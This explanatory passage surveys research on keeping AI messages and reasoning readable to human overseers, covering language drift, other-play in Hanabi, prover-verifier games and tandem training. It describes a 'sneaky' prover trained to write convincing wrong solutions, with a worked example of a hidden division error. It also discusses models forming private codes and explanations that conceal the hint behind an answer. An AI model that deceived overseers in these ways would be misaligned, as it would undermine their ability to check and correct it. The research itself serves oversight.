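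The fluency reward repaired much of the damage, but it measures only the form of a message. Lee and colleagues note that a speaker who means "2 elephants and 1 lion" could earn the reward by writing "democracy is a political system", as long as the listener knew what that sentence stood for. In practice the errors were milder. A message about an old man in a black jacket left out "black" and ended in stray quotation marks, which are common in the language model's training text. With the picture reward, the message included "black" again.

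Keeping the English readable did not hurt performance in this game, since both extra rewards improved the German. The reference text also affected the English score, which reached 25.1 without any picture reward when the language model was trained on picture captions instead of encyclopedia articles. However, no people read the messages, and BLEU doesn't distinguish a harmless rewording from a misleading one.

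The picture reward is harder to apply to AI explanations because an overseer has no picture of a model's hidden state. The nearest substitute so far is the text the model was reading. Bazzani and Mossing's judge used that text, with the limits already described.

Another way to keep explanations readable is to penalize the speaker for moving away from its starting point, as NLA training does after its warm start. This is stricter than a fluency reward because it compares each message with what the starting speaker would have written about the same input. A sentence about democracy would receive a large penalty if the input were a picture of elephants.

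In the mathematics experiment by Jiao and colleagues, a penalty of the usual strength made the reasoning no more probable under a copy of the original model than no penalty did. A penalty a hundred times stronger did make it more probable, but lowered accuracy by about five points.

This method has been tested with people in the picture game that Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman used to study drift. Training on the game had reduced success with people, and the penalty reversed less than half of that reduction.

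### Repeated lessons

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, use no penalty. They borrow an idea from research on how languages evolve, which is that a language becomes more regular when each generation has to learn it from a limited number of examples. Their training repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher.
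2. Let the teacher and its listener play the game for a limited number of steps, so that both get better at it.
3. Have the teacher write messages for many inputs.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, again for a limited number of steps, and let the student's listener adjust.

A student with little time to learn should pick up the regular parts of the teacher's language and miss its quirks. The researchers checked this by measuring the probability that an ordinary language model assigned to the teacher's and the student's English. In most cycles, the student's English was more probable than that of the teacher it had just imitated.

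In the same French-English-German game, ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and left the English score unchanged. The researchers also tried mixing human-written examples into the game training. When the examples had little weight, the German improved but the English drifted. Giving them more weight made the English score up to 1.2 points higher than under iterated learning, but the German score up to 3.6 points lower.

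The method improved fluency more than meaning. The English became 11% more probable under the language model, but a model that matches sentences to pictures was no better at matching it than before. The method may find consistent changes of meaning especially hard to remove. If a teacher had swapped "refuse" and "comply" throughout, a student could learn the new usage as easily as the old one. The short game phases make such a swap less likely to arise, but imitation wouldn't filter it out.

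The cycles also protect the English only while they continue. When Lu and colleagues stopped them after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and switched to ordinary training, the English deteriorated sharply. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), they report that iterated learning also makes the model worse at predicting human text, while training that mixes in human examples can collapse at a late stage. They combine the two methods to reduce both problems. All the readers in Lu and colleagues' first study were models, as in the work by Lee and colleagues.

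### Changing the listener

A speaker and listener trained together can drift away from language that outsiders understand, because each has to suit only the other. To counter this, a developer can change the listener instead of constraining the text. Rita and colleagues replaced the listener after every update, while Vaduguru and colleagues used a fixed listener trained on human descriptions. Only the fixed listener has support from tests with people.

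A more ambitious version trains a population of speakers and listeners in changing pairs, so a quirk that only two of them share is of little use with the others. But a larger group can also settle on a private code. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tried population training in a cooperative card game, and the resulting agents could not play well with partners from outside their training.

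A game that Hu and colleagues use for a different purpose shows why. Two players who can't talk to each other each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, each scores 1 point for any of nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the 1-point levers, such as the fourth. A population of a hundred will do the same, because everyone in it benefits from agreeing. A second population may settle on the seventh, and then any player from the first scores zero with any player from the second. Adding members to the populations doesn't make them more likely to choose the same lever as each other.

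A population whose members start with different conventions would help. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) deliberately varies the conventions within the training group. For language models, that probably means using different model families, since copies of one model tend to describe things the same way. Jiao and colleagues suggest a pool of partners that differ in skill, style and language, but haven't tested one. Running several partners also takes more compute than running one, and even a varied group of models may share habits that people lack.

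### Making arbitrary signals useless

Hu and colleagues' solution, *other-play*, starts from the observation that the nine 1-point levers are interchangeable, so a stranger has no reason to prefer any one of them. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, and so score 0.11 points on average. If both pick the 0.9 lever, they always get 0.9. Ordinary training never leads to this choice because a pair that can agree in advance does better with a 1-point lever.

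The same reasoning applies to the red, yellow and green lights from Lewis's game. Suppose a model can signal its state to its overseer by showing her one of three lights, or show her the evidence for that state with a penalty of 0.1 points. A correct response is worth 1 point. With the partner it trained with, the model scores 1 point using the lights and 0.9 using the evidence. With a new overseer who has learned her own code at random, it averages 1/3 using the lights but still scores 0.9 using the evidence if she can understand it.

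Other-play makes the training partner behave like that new overseer. In every round, the program relabels the interchangeable parts of the game at random, separately for each player. If φ is a relabeling and J is the pair's score, training looks for the strategies that maximize

the average over all φ of J(speaker, φ(listener)).

A code that depends on the color of a light now scores 1/3 in training too, so the speaker learns to show the evidence.

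The larger test used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints to tell each other which cards have a certain color or number, and a perfect game scores 25. Players trained together can develop private meanings for hints. One agent hinted a particular color to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

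| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| With other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| With both | 24.1 | 22.1 |

In the extra task, the agent predicted whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or unknown. By itself, this task helped slightly more than other-play. Like RECAP, it makes the agent track specified facts, which apparently left less room for private meanings.

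Hu and colleagues then tested their best other-play agent with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with it and one with a strong agent trained in the ordinary way. With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.8 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the ordinary agent, they averaged 9.2 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The ordinary agent had scored 21.0 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so for this agent too, scores with similar agents were a poor guide to scores with people.

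The designers have to say in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues shuffled only the colors, and one agent got around the shuffling by using a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card".

This limitation becomes serious for English. The link between the word "refuse" and refusing is also arbitrary, so a program that shuffled all the words would stop the speaker from using them in their usual senses. Yet English is the one convention the overseer wants the speaker to keep, because she already knows it. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* makes the related criticism that agents trained this way fail with partners who rely on specialized conventions. A developer could exempt ordinary meanings from the shuffle, but would then need another method to define and enforce them.

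Off-belief learning doesn't require a list of interchangeable parts. Each agent interprets its partner's past moves as though a fixed reference player had made them, and plans its future moves as though both players will follow the new strategy. If the reference player gives hints at random, a hint about blue tells the listener only which cards are blue, so she is much like the literal listener in RSA. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) proves that, for a given reference player, independent training runs all reach the same strategy. In Hanabi, this strategy scored 20.9 without conventions, about three points below agents that use them. The agents also played well with a model that imitated human players, but that is weaker evidence than games with people.

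Hints keep some meaning under off-belief learning because the rules of Hanabi don't allow false ones. Explanations have no such rule, so an overseer who assumed that a speaker wrote sentences at random would learn nothing from them. To use the method for explanations, a developer would need a reference speaker that already writes truthful English, which is much of what the training was supposed to achieve.

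*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) raises a similar problem for both methods. Removing arbitrary conventions doesn't determine which of several equally good choices the agents should coordinate on. The paper proposes giving the agents a signal based on what they are both attending to.

### A verifier and two provers

All the methods so far aim to make a message mean the same thing to an outsider as to the speaker's partner. They do little against a speaker that writes clear English to win approval for a wrong answer. *Prover-verifier games* address this by training a model to write convincing wrong answers, so that the reader learns to reject them.

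Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers. The *verifier* is a small model that reads a solution and scores how likely it is to be correct. The *prover* is a much larger model that writes solutions in one of two roles, depending on its prompt. The *helpful* prover earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. The *sneaky* prover earns one for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier. Each round has two phases:

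1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practices both roles against this verifier. Its new solutions, including the misleading ones, then go into the next verifier's training data.

The game is designed to produce two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same type can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game reaches equilibrium exactly when both hold. In this equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as possible. The proof allows the prover to be any function, so it doesn't guarantee that real networks will reach this equilibrium.

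The sneaky prover's errors became more subtle over the rounds. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution adds up the rooms correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates need four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. Every other step follows correctly, so a reader has to check the division to find the mistake.

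### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct and gave them 45 seconds for each. They excluded four people whose judgments were no better than chance and collected about 16,000 judgments. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people could judge them about as well as they could judge the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems.

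But the helpful prover solved about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). This loss of accuracy is called the *legibility tax*. The models were from 2024 and the problems were easy, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current systems.

Among methods that reward checkable text, this one has the strongest human results, because the readers had to judge wrong solutions as well as right ones. The evidence about deliberate deception is weaker. In a pilot study, people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds, but the ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. If neither explains the decline, the method also produces a model that gets better at misleading people, which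 a developer would have to keep contained.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen settings were the cause. Either way, a developer can't assume that any weaker model can stand in for a human reader.

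The method also needs problems with known answers, since otherwise nobody would know which of the provers' solutions to reward. This limits it to cases where an overseer needs the least help, unless provers trained this way also write clearly on harder problems. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single set of problems and did not test whether the clarity carries over.

### Handing over to a weaker model

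Another test of whether a reader can follow a solution is to have the reader finish it. *Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025; published at EACL 2026) builds this test into training. A stronger model, the *senior*, writes each solution together with a weaker one, the *junior*, and a coin flip decides which of them writes each word. If the final answer is right, the senior learns from the joint solution, while the junior never changes. The senior therefore does best by writing steps that the junior can continue without making a mistake.

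In the first experiment, both models came from the Llama-2 family. The senior had learned a special notation for arithmetic from its training on school mathematics, and used it in 99% of its answers. After 20 updates of tandem training, it had stopped using the notation. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the figure at 99%, so the change came from training with the junior. The senior's accuracy also fell during tandem training, from 39% to 33%, compared with 24% for the junior. Some of this loss probably came from the simple learning rule, since accuracy also fell when the researchers applied the rule without a junior.

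They also gave the junior prompts in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and in every case the senior switched from English to the junior's language. This shows that the method has a strong effect, but the senior learns to suit the junior, so an overseer benefits only to the extent that she reads like the junior. West and colleagues warn that private codes could develop if both models are trained, and they recommend anchoring the pair to human language in that case.

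Jiao and colleagues used a version of this method with newer models for the turn-taking in their mathematics experiment. To test the result, they had the two models alternate at each reasoning step. The tandem-trained senior kept 99.8% of its solo score when alternating, compared with 94.3% for a senior trained in the ordinary way. Tandem training hardly affected the solo score, so its main drawback was the extra computing time, with training taking 9.4 hours instead of 7.8.

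A successful handoff doesn't prove that the junior understood what came before. As Jiao and colleagues note, the junior might correct the senior's errors or solve part of the problem independently. The senior also resumes after each of the junior's steps, so it can repair a misunderstanding. Giving the junior a partial solution that contains a mistake and checking whether it detects the mistake would be more informative. Neither tandem study tested human readers. Also, following a solution closely enough to continue it is a different skill from judging whether it is right.

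### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Prover-verifier games and tandem training both train a model to reason in readable text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested instead letting one model reason without that constraint and having another turn the result into something readable. They expected this to reduce the accuracy lost by training for readability. They also worried that training the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions.

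Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a *solver* only to get the right answer, then freeze it. A *translator* then rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier. The translator again has two roles, a faithful one that has to reach the same answer as the solver and a sneaky one that has to argue for a wrong answer. On new school problems, the solver scored 57.0% alone and 56.9% with the translator. Their own version of the ordinary game, in which one model does both jobs, scored only 22.3%.

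The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separation, because the single prover had to write its proof without reasoning first, whereas the translator started from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may be another main cause of the gap. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the two rounds of training.

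Accuracy should barely fall, because the translator only has to copy the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this *faithfulness*, but the word usually means something much stronger when applied to explanations. Here it requires only that the two texts end with the same answer, whatever the steps in between.

Suppose a solver answers D to a biology question because the prompt says that a professor favors D. The translator could write a textbook argument for D. If D is correct, the argument can be sound, and the verifier should accept it, giving the overseer a good reason to believe the answer. But she wouldn't know about the hint, so she would be surprised if the solver followed the professor to a wrong answer on the next question. If D is wrong, a good verifier will reject the argument, but the overseer still won't learn that the hint led to the error.

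The readable text therefore proves the answer, but only by luck does it show how the solver reached it. Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction when they say that legibility lets a reader check a solution without considering how the prover reasoned. A proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a bridge design is safe, but someone deciding whether to trust the designer with the next bridge needs to know how the designer reached the design.

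A developer could test for the second by changing a step in the solver's written solution while keeping its answer, then checking whether the translation changes to match. Another test is to have readers use the translation to predict what the solver will do when the hint is gone, as in Hase and Potts's counterfactual tests. Kim and Lee ran neither test. Even a translation that passed the first test would contain only what the solver wrote down, and the solver's own text may leave out the hint.

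Separation does have one advantage for an overseer who wants the report, because training the translator doesn't change the solver and so adds no pressure on it to write text that pleases readers. If the overseer keeps the solver's original text, another model can compare it with the translation and point out steps that the translator added or dropped.
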